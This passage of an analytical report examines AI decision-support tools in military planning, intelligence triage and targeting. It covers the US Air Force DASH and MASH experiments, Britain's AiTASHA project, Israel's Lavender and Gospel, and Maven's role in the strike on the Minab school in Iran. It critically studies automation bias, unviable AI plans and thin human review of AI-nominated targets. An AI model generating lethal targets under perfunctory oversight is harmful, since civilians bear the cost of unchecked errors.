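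Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the participants included both junior and senior people (*Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*). The unfamiliar task was also realistic. During DASH 2, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment, which a future war might require him to do. The 48% may therefore be a fair measure of how today's battle managers perform on problems they have not trained for. It does not show how experienced joint planners would do, or how much the same people would improve with a few months' training.

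If fewer than half of people's own plans were workable, the same people may also struggle to recognise a bad plan from the software. A battle manager who knows little about jammers benefits most from a tool that can plan with them, but is also least able to notice when the tool misuses one. Checking a plan can be easier than writing one, so people might still check plans well. The Air Force could test this by giving them a mix of sound and faulty plans to judge.

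### How much faster

Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the DASH 3 tools produced courses of action in under one minute and were "up to 90% faster than traditional methods". A 90% reduction from 19 minutes would still leave almost two minutes, so the two claims are compatible only if the baselines differ or the timings cover different things. Henley does not explain the discrepancy.

The DASH 2 figures vary even more. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster than people. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same project, said that AI produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people needed about 16 minutes for three. By his figures, the AI produced its set of plans 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the time per plan and gave a factor of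 400. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reported a thirtyfold increase in options, far more than Claude's ten plans against three. Claude may have been describing one example and Henley the whole experiment.

Estimates of how much faster a crew becomes are much lower. In DASH 1, the human-machine team's average decision time fell by a factor of seven. At the May 2026 experiment, Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and could now complete five or six in that time, or roughly one every ten minutes. If the software took less than one of those minutes, as in DASH 3, people accounted for nearly all the rest, and faster software would barely help. Working five to seven times faster would still be very valuable in combat, provided the decisions were at least as good.

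### Plans that would not have worked

Claude also told reporters that some of the AI's plans in DASH 2 were not viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud that would hamper the sensor. A reader would have to know both the weapon and the weather to spot the error. Mohan also said that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, and saw this partly as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better.

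Claude replied that the programmers had only two weeks, too little time to build in every check, and that a tool for real operations would take longer to develop. But he also said that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to confirm that each plan was viable and make the decision, and that even a highly automated process would need a person to decide at some point. Henley reported that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. That improvement was a projection, and fixing a fault found in one set of problems does not guarantee the same score on the next.

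DASH 3 does not show that the Air Force has solved the weather problem, because the simulation could not fully include weather. Staff introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could do well on that test and still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant AI output, in DASH 3. But 3% of even the best tool's plans were not both viable and tactically valid, and a plan can fall short in this way even if nothing in it is invented.

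He also told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners. Generating courses of action, he said, is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

### MASH and the results published in September 2026

The May 2026 experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), linked the tasks of the three earlier sprints (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). One tool recommended what could be done about a target, a second ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third built courses of action around those rankings. Six companies and one military team took part, and Space Force personnel worked alongside the battle managers.

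Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that data analysis was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions. He gave no figure for the quality of the plans. Sochia's statement is the most specific evidence of a benefit, but it comes from one participant, whose team had also practised for a week.

In September 2026, the Air Force published results from another experiment, which Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, calls the latest DASH. The results are easy to mistake for the final results of MASH, because both events took place in Las Vegas, lasted two weeks and included Space Force personnel. Henley's photographs of the DASH date from July, and the solicitation, in Govly's *AFRL Solicitation* (2026), also scheduled a separate DASH for 13 to 23 July, with up to $36,000 for each company. The solicitation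 was for software to position forces and keep them ready, but a caption to one of Henley's photographs mentions recommended actions against targets and courses of action, so the July teams may have combined old and new tasks.

The September article contains no figures for speed or workable plans. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said it showed that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources. Her colleagues' software assessed runs in real time, with and without the companies' tools, so the Air Force has at least some of the data needed to compare crews with and without AI. Publishing error rates for both kinds of crew, and for the AI tools alone, would show more about the tools' value than another measure of speed.

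### Three hundred plans for one problem

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours to read those for one problem, and 50 hours for all 20. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be invalid, and even at 97% nine would be.

In its request for proposals for the course-of-action sprint, the Air Force predicted that the software would generate more plans than people could analyse by hand, and suggested displaying them as a hypergraph, a network diagram in which one link can join several items. The DASH 2 tools ranked their options and often gave reasons for the ranking. A battle manager with 20 problems to solve in an hour has three minutes for each, enough to read six options at 30 seconds apiece. The battle manager then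 chooses among 2% of the options, because the software has already excluded the rest.

The share of valid plans among the 300 does not reveal how many of those six are valid. That depends on whether the ranking pushes bad plans down or up, as an invented example with 210 good plans and 90 bad ones shows:

| Chance that a bad plan reaches the shortlist, relative to a good one | Bad plans on the shortlist | Average number among six |
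|---|---|---|
| Half | 18% | 1.1 |
| Equal | 30% | 1.8 |
| Double | 46% | 2.8 |

A ranking can favour bad plans because the software may overlook what makes them bad. If it ignores cloud, it may score an infrared weapon that is close and ready to fire, but blocked by cloud, above a slower alternative that would work. More generally, each plan's score combines its real merit with some error, and the top-scoring plan tends to be one whose error raised its score. If merit and error both follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount, error will typically account for half of the top plan's lead over the average plan. Generating more plans increases both the expected lead and the overestimate.

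### What the ranking decides for the commander

Ohlund said that the tools ranked options by the commander's intent, a statement of what the operation should achieve. Software can use that statement only if a person or a model translates it into priorities the software can compare. Suppose plan A reaches the target in 20 minutes with a 10% risk of losing an aircraft, and plan B takes 45 minutes with a 2% risk. Plan A saves 25 minutes but adds eight percentage points of risk, so the software will rank it first only if it treats each minute saved as worth more than 0.32 percentage points of risk. How much danger to accept for speed is a judgement for the commander, but it is already built into the software's ranking.

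Commanders could set that number themselves, or at least see how the ranking changes when the number changes. The reasons that the DASH 2 tools gave for their rankings help only if they include these trade-offs. For example, "fastest available strike" explains why plan A ranked first, but doesn't show that plan B would have ranked first under a slightly different priority.

Filtering is harder to oversee than ranking, because a person can question a plan on the screen but cannot easily notice that a better one is missing. A shortlist may also offer less choice than it seems to. Six high-scoring plans could all send the same bomber by slightly different routes, while the only plan that uses a ship ranks tenth. A designer could reserve places on the shortlist for different kinds of plans, and reviewers could regularly inspect a sample of the rejected plans. Both would take some of the commander's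 or staff's time, but far less than reading all 300.

Linking tools, as in MASH, adds more such decisions. If the first tool leaves out an action, neither of the others can plan for it. Errors can also accumulate. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in only 73% of cases. For all three to be right in 97% of cases, each would have to be right about 99% of the time. DefenseScoop reports that different companies built the three tools in each simulation, so no single company was responsible for all the priorities behind a plan.

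Ohlund described this arrangement to SIGNAL Media as "human-on-the-loop", in which the computer makes, prioritises and sequences the recommendations and leaves some final decisions to the person. By the usual definition, the person is still in the loop, because nothing happens without approval. But by his description, the software does more of the deciding than the word "recommendation" suggests. Officers face a similar problem with AI-recommended targets in wars such as those in Gaza and Iran.

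The Air Force has reasons to accept some filtering. Human staffs also filter, and a crew that produces three plans in 16 minutes leaves many possibilities unconsidered. DefenseScoop reported that working with other services' equipment in DASH 2 led several battle managers to think of options beyond the aircraft they knew. A ranked list of six plans can therefore give a commander more real choice than three plans from a tired staff, but that depends on the quality and variety of the six. The Air Force could measure both by having experts score the shortlist and a sample of the rejected plans without knowing which plans had been shortlisted.

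Such scoring will become harder as the experiments develop. Ohlund said in September that the next ones would continue to use game theory and set ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, in which people must weigh trade-offs. Experts can still check whether a bomber has enough fuel, but they may disagree about which plan is best, as medics do in triage. A high percentage of workable plans would therefore be weak evidence that the software had put the right one first.

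## AI help for intelligence analysts: the British AiTASHA project

Intelligence analysts also have more material than they can read, and software could choose what they look at first. A report the software ranks low may be the only sign of an attack, whereas a low-ranked battle plan is usually one of several ways to do a job. British researchers are developing such software in a project called AI Intelligence Triage and Acquisition Support for Human-centred Analysis (AiTASHA), where "triage" means sorting information by how urgently somebody should read it.

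Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research* describes AiTASHA as a two-year, £1.25 million programme. Richard Walters of the Alan Turing Institute leads it, with several universities as partners. The software is meant to recommend which existing data an analyst should review first and which new data would be most useful to collect. Collecting data can cause delay or add risk, so analysts cannot ask for everything.

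The project will adapt predictive models built around expert judgement, according to Jim Smith, a statistician quoted in the University of Warwick's *New research consortium will use AI to support national security analysts*. Cardiff University's *New research consortium will use AI to support and enhance intelligence analysis* (2025) adds that the grant pays for four postdoctoral researchers. These announcements describe aims and contain no test results. The partners announced the project in late 2025, so a two-year programme would probably finish around the end of 2027.

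AiTASHA's stated aim is to make analysts' assessments faster and more confident, but confidence can rise without a matching gain in accuracy, as it did in the first Wharton experiment. A trial of AiTASHA would therefore have to measure whether the assessments were right.

### When a new report is worth collecting

The standard way to decide whether to collect more data is to calculate the expected value of information, which is the expected result of the best decision after seeing the new data minus the expected result of the best decision without it. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces this idea back at least to the statistician David Blackwell. The AiTASHA announcements do not name a method, but this calculation addresses the choice they describe.

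In an invented example, a convoy can take a coast road or a longer inland route. Analysts put the chance of an ambush on the coast road at 30%. An ambush would mean a loss of 100 units, so the coast road has an expected loss of 30. The inland route always means a loss of 20, so the commander chooses it, and would switch to the coast road only if the chance of an ambush fell below 20%.

The analysts could ask an informant, who would report an ambush 60% of the time if there was one and 40% if there was none. They could also send a drone, for which the figures were 90% and 10%.

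| Source | Chance of ambush if the source reports one | Chance of ambush if it reports none | Expected cost of the best decision | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informant | 39% | 22% | 20 | 0 |
| Drone | 79% | 5% | 9.8 | 10.2 |

The drone would report no ambush 66% of the time, and the convoy would then take the coast road at an expected cost of about 4.5 units. Otherwise, the convoy would take the detour. The average cost would be 9.8 units, so the flight is worthwhile if it costs less than 10.2. The informant would change the analysts' estimate but not the route, because the chance of an ambush would stay above 20% whatever he reported. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) states the general rule that information has no value if it never changes the best action.

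Scoring each report separately can still be a mistake. If two independent informants of this quality both reported no ambush, the chance of an ambush would fall to 16%, and the convoy could take the coast road. Together, their reports are worth 1.2 units, although either one alone is worth nothing. Software that valued them one at a time would put both at the bottom of the list, which is a serious weakness because analysts often have to piece together fragments.

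The result also depends on what the decision-maker stands to lose. If the loss from the detour were 25 units instead of 20, a single informant would be worth 1.5. Somebody has to choose these numbers, as with the priorities in the Air Force's planning tools, and much intelligence work begins before anyone has a specific decision to make. Under the standards set by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA, 2025), British analysts should identify collection that would alter their uncertainty. The informant meets this standard, which may be the better test for early warning because nobody yet knows which decision the information will affect.

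The calculation also assumes that people use information as well as possible, but *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that they may misinterpret it. They may also collect too little. In an experiment in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), participants could buy extra evidence before judging someone. An ideal decision-maker would always have bought at least three pieces, but participants bought fewer in 54% of cases, even though the evidence was cheap. Software that recommends collecting more information could correct this.

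A theoretical example in *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows that AI advice can also have the opposite effect. A person sorts cases into three high-stakes categories and one routine category, and gathering evidence takes effort. Without advice, the person never chooses "routine", because getting a high-stakes case right is worth six times as much as getting a routine one right. Most of the time, the AI's advice raises the probability that a case is routine from 62% to 70%. The person then starts to choose "routine" and gathers less evidence, which lowers the reward from sorting cases correctly. In the model, the saved effort outweighs this loss, but an intelligence service might not accept that trade if the misclassified cases included an attack.

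### Errors the analyst never sees

Suppose software ranks 10,000 reports a day and an analyst reads the top 200. Fifty reports are important, and 40 of those are in the top 200. One in five of the reports she reads is important, compared with one in 200 overall, so she has good reason to trust the ranking. But she has no sign that she has missed the other ten important reports.

However skilled she is, she catches none of those ten errors, so *c* in the formula for human review is zero for them. Explanations and confidence displays do not help her find them if they appear only beside the reports she opens. The air-defence officer on the *Vincennes* could have found the error by glancing at a readout, but the analyst would have to search 9,800 reports.

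Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, warn that AI triage may lead to "searching for a needle in the same haystack repeatedly". Their report, for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, describes how a biased model can influence what an agency collects, and how the new data can then make the model more confident in its bias. AiTASHA could be exposed to this because it is meant to recommend both what to read and what to collect.

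Analysts already leave most material unread. Officials told Hughes and colleagues that time pressure limited them to the sources they thought most relevant, and that AI triage would let them consider more. If an analyst using a keyword search would find only 20 of 50 important reports, software that finds 40 is a clear improvement. But if a whole agency used the same ranking, its analysts would tend to miss the same ten reports, whereas analysts who search in their own ways miss different ones.

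One remedy is to read a random sample of the low-ranked material. If the analyst read 100 of the 9,800 rejected reports each day, in 30 days she would find about three of the 300 important reports that the software had missed. This is a poor way to recover missed reports, but it would let her estimate how many there are. The estimate would be rough, since finding three is consistent with anywhere from about 60 to 860 missed reports that month. Reading the sample would also increase her daily reading by half.

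An agency could learn more from the same reviewing effort by sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely, such as just below the cut-off or in languages the software handles badly, and correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. Part of the sample should still come from the lowest-ranked reports, because a report of an unfamiliar kind of threat may rank last. Reviewers should not know which reports the software rejected, or they may skim them.

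Staff could also insert old reports that turned out to matter and see where the software ranks them, although this tests only for known kinds of threat. After an attack, they could check how the software had ranked any earlier warnings. They could also run a different search method and read the reports on which the two disagree, but this helps only if the methods make different mistakes.

Records of everyday use cannot replace such checks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant for analysts who investigate security alerts. The analysts chose which alerts to show it, and its reasoning influenced them, so their records were neither a random sample nor an independent test of its accuracy. The paper suggests hiring other analysts to redo some cases.

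### Experiments with analysts and language models

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a research survey, found no paper that tested whether AI-assisted intelligence leads to better decisions. One system in the survey produced reports with 96% citation accuracy, but that figure does not measure whether the reports left out important sources.

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) report the closest test for military intelligence in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*. They randomly assigned 30 students on a master's course in intelligence and security studies to work with or without AI. All the students had to brief a military leader on the poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria, using the same 50 news articles from 2017. About a third of the articles were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in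 passing, and a third were unrelated.

One group used a tool called deepCOM, which answered questions with a language model, summarised articles, and highlighted names, places and dates. The other group had a keyword search and saw the opening words of each paragraph instead of a summary. Participants had 25 minutes to answer factual questions, giving at least one source for each answer, and five minutes to judge how likely various statements were.

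The AI group produced better assessments, and its probability estimates were closer to those of experts. Encouragingly, it was no more confident in its sources than the other group. But the sample was small, and one of the researchers worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Nitzl and colleagues chose only articles that contained both "Syria" and "poison gas", so a search for those words could not separate useful articles from useless ones. This gave the language model an advantage, though not necessarily an unfair one, because real archives often have the same problem.

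The experiment provides less evidence about hidden errors, because participants had 25 minutes for 50 articles, enough to open each one for half a minute. Researchers could repeat it with thousands of articles, again knowing which were useful, and count how many useful ones each group never opened. They could also test the AI alone to find out whether the analysts improved on it.

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, eighteen security analysts at Google compared summaries of 50 real incidents, written by a person, a language model, or both together. Their preferences can show which summary is more useful to a reader, but not whether it leads to a better response to the incident.

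Evidence from finance is less favourable. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate in AI-assisted reports. A machine-learning model that forecast from the same information showed no significant decline, so the problem was probably how the analysts processed that information. The comparison is imperfect because the model may have benefited from data about the future. Still, it suggests that better triage will not help if it gives analysts more good material than they can absorb.

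### What to tell a minister

Decision-makers who act on an intelligence assessment may never see the software used to produce it. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the CETaS study to find out what these decision-makers need to know. Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional election-security scenario, using invented results from a plausible AI classifier.

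The officials questioned the AI's findings more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They had more confidence in its ability to identify events than to explain their causes. They were willing to let it trigger an investigation, but wanted other evidence before taking high-stakes action. This rule is sensible if the other evidence is independent, but if the same triage software selected that evidence, its agreement with the AI's findings is weaker confirmation than it appears.

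Participants' technical knowledge varied so much that the experts led the discussion and left others out of parts of it. One participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The exercise did not measure whether caution led to better decisions. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

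Participants generally agreed that most final assessments need only mention that AI was used, because the analyst remains responsible for weighing the AI's errors. Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical detail in stages. Analysts would first see several measures, including error rates and the origin of the training data. They would reduce these to the model's accuracy and past consistency, then to a single confidence rating that informs the wording of the assessment.

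This would spare a minister a page of statistics, but it could hide the errors specific to triage. One measure on the analysts' list is recall, the share of relevant items that a system finds. In the invented example, recall is 80%, but the software handles 98.3% of all reports correctly, because most are unimportant and it leaves them out. A rating based on overall accuracy would look excellent despite the ten missed warnings. An analyst should report poor recall separately, as a gap in coverage.

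The study recommended standard wording for AI-related uncertainty and guidance on when to disclose the use of AI. It also called for:

- assessments that non-specialists can understand, with technical details on request;
- a review of analysts' training needs;
- basic AI training for decision-makers and their staff;
- short, optional expert briefings before high-stakes meetings;
- formal accreditation of AI systems used in intelligence.

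PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*, which the government published in March 2025, sets out a probability scale on which "likely" means roughly 55% to 75%. It also requires a high, moderate or low confidence rating and a statement of where the remaining uncertainty comes from. An analyst could use that statement to disclose that software had filtered the evidence. But neither this guidance nor the analytical standards published the same day mention AI, so they do not provide the wording that Hughes and colleagues wanted. The intelligence agencies may have internal guidance that does.

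Training also seems to lag behind use. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay that has not been peer reviewed, claims that most intelligence analysts receive little training in what AI outputs represent. Standard wording may not be enough without such training. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear how analysts use a model's statements of uncertainty, or how much those statements affect their reliance on the model.

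## AI-recommended targets in Gaza and Iran

Israel used AI to help compile lists of people and buildings to target in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The United States did the same in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Both militaries say that people make the decisions. It is harder to establish how carefully those people checked the software's proposals, because most of the detailed evidence comes from anonymous insiders.

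### What Lavender and Gospel reportedly do

The fullest account of the Israeli systems is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers. All six had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. According to Fortune (2024), the magazine shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage does not independently confirm them.

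The officers described Lavender as a program that rates how likely a person is to be a militant. It learned from data on people whom Israel already considered members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and picked out features they shared. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for those features. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100, and a high rating made a person a potential target.

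The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gave examples of such features in a 2021 book published under a pen name, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book does not name Lavender, but if Lavender used similar features, the war would have made them less reliable. One officer told +972 Magazine that people in Gaza change phones all the time in wartime, lose them, or give them to a friend or a wife.

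Lavender's training data may also have been faulty. A source who had worked with the team that trained it said the data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A classifier trained on such data learns to associate a civil servant's pattern of calls with militancy. A later accuracy check would miss the problem if the checkers used the same loose definition of a militant, because they would count the civil servants as correct identifications.

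The second system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings and other structures as targets. An earlier +972 report, which The Conversation summarises, claimed that it generates targets "almost automatically". A third program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracked people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they entered their family homes.

### Twenty seconds for each person

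According to the officers, Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked, and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's selections without examining the intelligence behind them. Four of the six officers said that it had marked about 37,000 people, most of them suspected junior militants.

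A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked dozens a day. He only made sure that the target was a man, for example by listening to the voice, because the army assumed that the groups' military wings had no women. The only other check between a high rating and permission to bomb was an examination of the expected civilian casualties.

Twenty seconds can be enough for a useful check. The West Point cadets had even less time to identify an aircraft, but they could see the wings and tail for themselves. B. checked only whether the target was a man, which could catch an error only when Lavender had marked a woman. For men, *c* in the formula for human review was zero. The check would have missed most of the mistakes that the officers described. Some men shared a name and nickname with a militant, some did police or civil-defence work, and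 some were using a phone that a militant had given to his son or brother.

If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people, Lavender marked about 3,700 by mistake. The army's changing threshold is a more serious problem with this figure than the sample size, since checking 300 people would give a margin of error of only three or four percentage points. B. said that on days with too few targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold, under constant pressure from above to find more.

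Lowering the threshold adds the people the software is least certain about. In a hypothetical example, a program marks 20,000 people as militants and is right about 90% of them, so 2,000 are mistakes. A lower threshold adds another 10,000 people, of whom only 60% are militants. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and the number of mistakes triples to 6,000. Anyone who approved the extra targets because of the original 90% figure would be relying on a test that did not include them.

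The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that Israel routinely runs its AI systems at confidence levels as low as 80%. It also described a 20-second review, called a "time constrained target". If the software's scores match its real success rate, an 80% confidence level would mean that the least certain targets had a one-in-five chance of being wrong. However, a score of 80 out of 100 may only show where a target ranks relative to others.

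Two of the officers defended Lavender to +972 Magazine. One, B., said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The other argued that in war it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, and that the army had to accept the resulting errors. Grief and anger can distort human judgement, so B.'s argument deserves to be tested. That would require comparing Lavender's errors with those of officers doing the same work by hand, and the testimony contains no such comparison.

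### The Israeli military's answer

The Israeli military rejected these claims. It told +972 Magazine that it does not use AI to incriminate people, that the tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify each target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes a statement in which the military described a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of operatives eligible for attack. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan likewise regard the use of tools such as Lavender and Gospel as a very preliminary part of targeting.

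The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. The military acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools to produce targets quickly, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. A rule can also require independent examination even if officers under pressure ignore it or treat it as a formality. The testimony about minimal checks concerns junior militants early in the war, so evidence of careful checks on targets who were senior commanders, or in later months, would not refute it.

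| Claim | Who made it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Israel uses automatic tools to produce targets quickly | Israeli military | Official statement |
| An analyst independently examines each target | Israeli military | Official statement |
| Lavender marked some 37,000 people | Four officers | Anonymous testimony; the military denies having a kill list |
| A sample check found 90% accuracy | Officers | Anonymous testimony about an internal test |
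| One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person | B. | Anonymous testimony |

None of these is an independent finding. Several officers agree, which makes it less likely that any one of them invented the story, but they may have repeated figures that circulated among colleagues, such as the 90%.

In late 2024, the Washington Post published its own investigation, which focused on Gospel. Israel used the system to generate hundreds of additional targets and refill its target bank, according to the version in the NZ Herald, and two people familiar with the operation said this allowed the bombing to continue without interruption. The Washington Post also found that senior officers had debated whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny, The Jerusalem Post reported. This suggests that others besides the six officers were concerned about the checks.

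People familiar with Israeli practice also told the Post that the military had greatly raised the number of civilian casualties it considered acceptable. Some of them argued that automation had enabled this by making it easy to generate many targets, including low-level militants, according to All Israel News. The military replied that the tools had, if anything, minimised collateral damage and made the process more accurate, Ynetnews reported.

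Greater accuracy in identifying militants would not necessarily have reduced civilian deaths, because commanders decided how many civilians a strike could kill and chose to attack junior militants at home. Two officers interviewed by +972 said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. A strike that killed the right man and 15 of his relatives and neighbours would count as a success in a test of Lavender's accuracy.

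### How Maven turns a detection into a strike

The American military's Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir, connects more of the process than Lavender reportedly does. Two reports describe how it works. One is Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based largely on unnamed officials. The other is by Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN article from May 2026. Together they give roughly this sequence:

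1. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture of the battlefield.
2. The software identifies possible military targets, and staff can also feed in sites that an intelligence database already lists.
3. A candidate target enters a digital workflow.
4. Staff use Maven to assess how the candidates fit the operation's objectives and to prepare a list of proposed targets.
5. Specialists such as intelligence analysts, imagery experts and lawyers review the proposals.
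6. A commander approves the strike, and a crew launches the weapon.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that this work used to involve eight or nine separate systems, with people moving each detection between them by hand. These transfers were slow and could introduce copying errors, but each one also required someone to look at the entry. A single workflow removes many of the transfers, so people have to look at each entry fewer times.

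A 2024 report by CSET compared a team of about 20 people using Maven with a targeting staff of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison measures staff size, not how fast the teams worked or how thoroughly they checked each target.

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff used to need hours to prepare lists of proposed targets (step 4), and that before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. This is the clearest published figure for time, but it covers only how long the list took to prepare, not how long anyone spent reviewing it.

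### Claude and the pace of the war in Iran

Maven also ran Claude, Anthropic's language model, and helped to generate and prioritise targets against Iran, according to Summers (2026) in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. Several sources familiar with the operations told Lyngaas that tools such as Claude had sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders, despite a legal fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on the military's use of the company's technology.

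Neither account describes what Claude received and produced for a particular target, and the risks depend on that. A model that summarises ten reports about a building may omit the one that identifies it as a school. A model that ranks buildings may put an outdated entry near the top, and one that searches a database will repeat any mistakes in it. A reviewer would need to check different evidence in each case.

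US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon counted 13,000 in the first weeks, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item relaying The Atlantic's reporting. Both figures count targets hit, but they do not show how many of those targets software had proposed or how many proposals people rejected.

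Michael Kurilla, the retired general who led US Central Command (Centcom) during the 2025 bombing of Iran, said that his command had built a system able to strike over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, with capacity for more. His successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using the same system in 2026. Kurilla also pointed out that more data requires more people to review potential targets, but the civilian-protection staff had shrunk.

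### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children killed, according to Lyngaas, whereas The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026) gives up to 168 as the total death toll. In an October letter, members of Congress cited a reported 175 civilian deaths, including 120 children (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026). The estimated totals are fairly close, so the main uncertainty is how many of the dead were children.

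The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times, walls and new entrances appear to have separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019, an American analyst recorded changes to the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility.

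The missiles therefore appear to have hit the place that planners had selected, but the description of what stood there was wrong. A more accurate missile could not have helped, and neither could a lawyer who assessed the strike assuming the description was true.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said that staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, along with other possible targets, and that it became a recommended target for the first day. They also said that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why the personnel expected this.

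This does not prove that AI nominated the school. People had classified the site years earlier, and the published account does not specify whether software, staff or both put it among the recommended targets. In May, Lyngaas wrote that it was still unclear whether AI had played any part in the mistake. The September account makes some role for AI more likely, but it comes from unnamed officials describing a report that is not public. Palantir denies there is any evidence that its software was at fault, and says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

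The officials and the company may both be right, since Maven may have worked as the contract required while its users believed it did more. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms. An officer who wrongly believes the software has checked the age of an image may skip that check, leaving the age unverified.

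After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. They could help, because software can compare thousands of records with recent images faster than people can. But they also give users more reason to assume Maven will find the errors. Their value depends on how often they miss facts that should rule out a target, which can't be judged from a few catches.

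It is unclear whether the school would have survived without AI. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that AI is only as good as its data, and that the same is true of people. Planners with paper maps and the same database could have chosen the same building. However, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack had shortened the time for finalising targets. If Maven made it feasible to prepare over 1,000 targets in that time, it may have contributed to the strike on the school even without a technical fault. Staff working more slowly might have prepared a shorter list, but the school could well have been on it, since it was part of a high-priority category, the Guard Corps' naval forces.

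### The reviewers who were missing

Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams examined the Minab site, according to officials involved in the investigation. These teams map where civilians live and gather, estimate how many are present and develop less risky ways to strike. Their review was not mandatory, but it had become routine in recent years.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's own team from ten people to one. According to the letter from the Office of Rep. Crow, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports the commands in this work, shrank from over 30 staff to seven. The officials said the cuts were only part of the explanation, because the military had also decided not to involve the group in planning.

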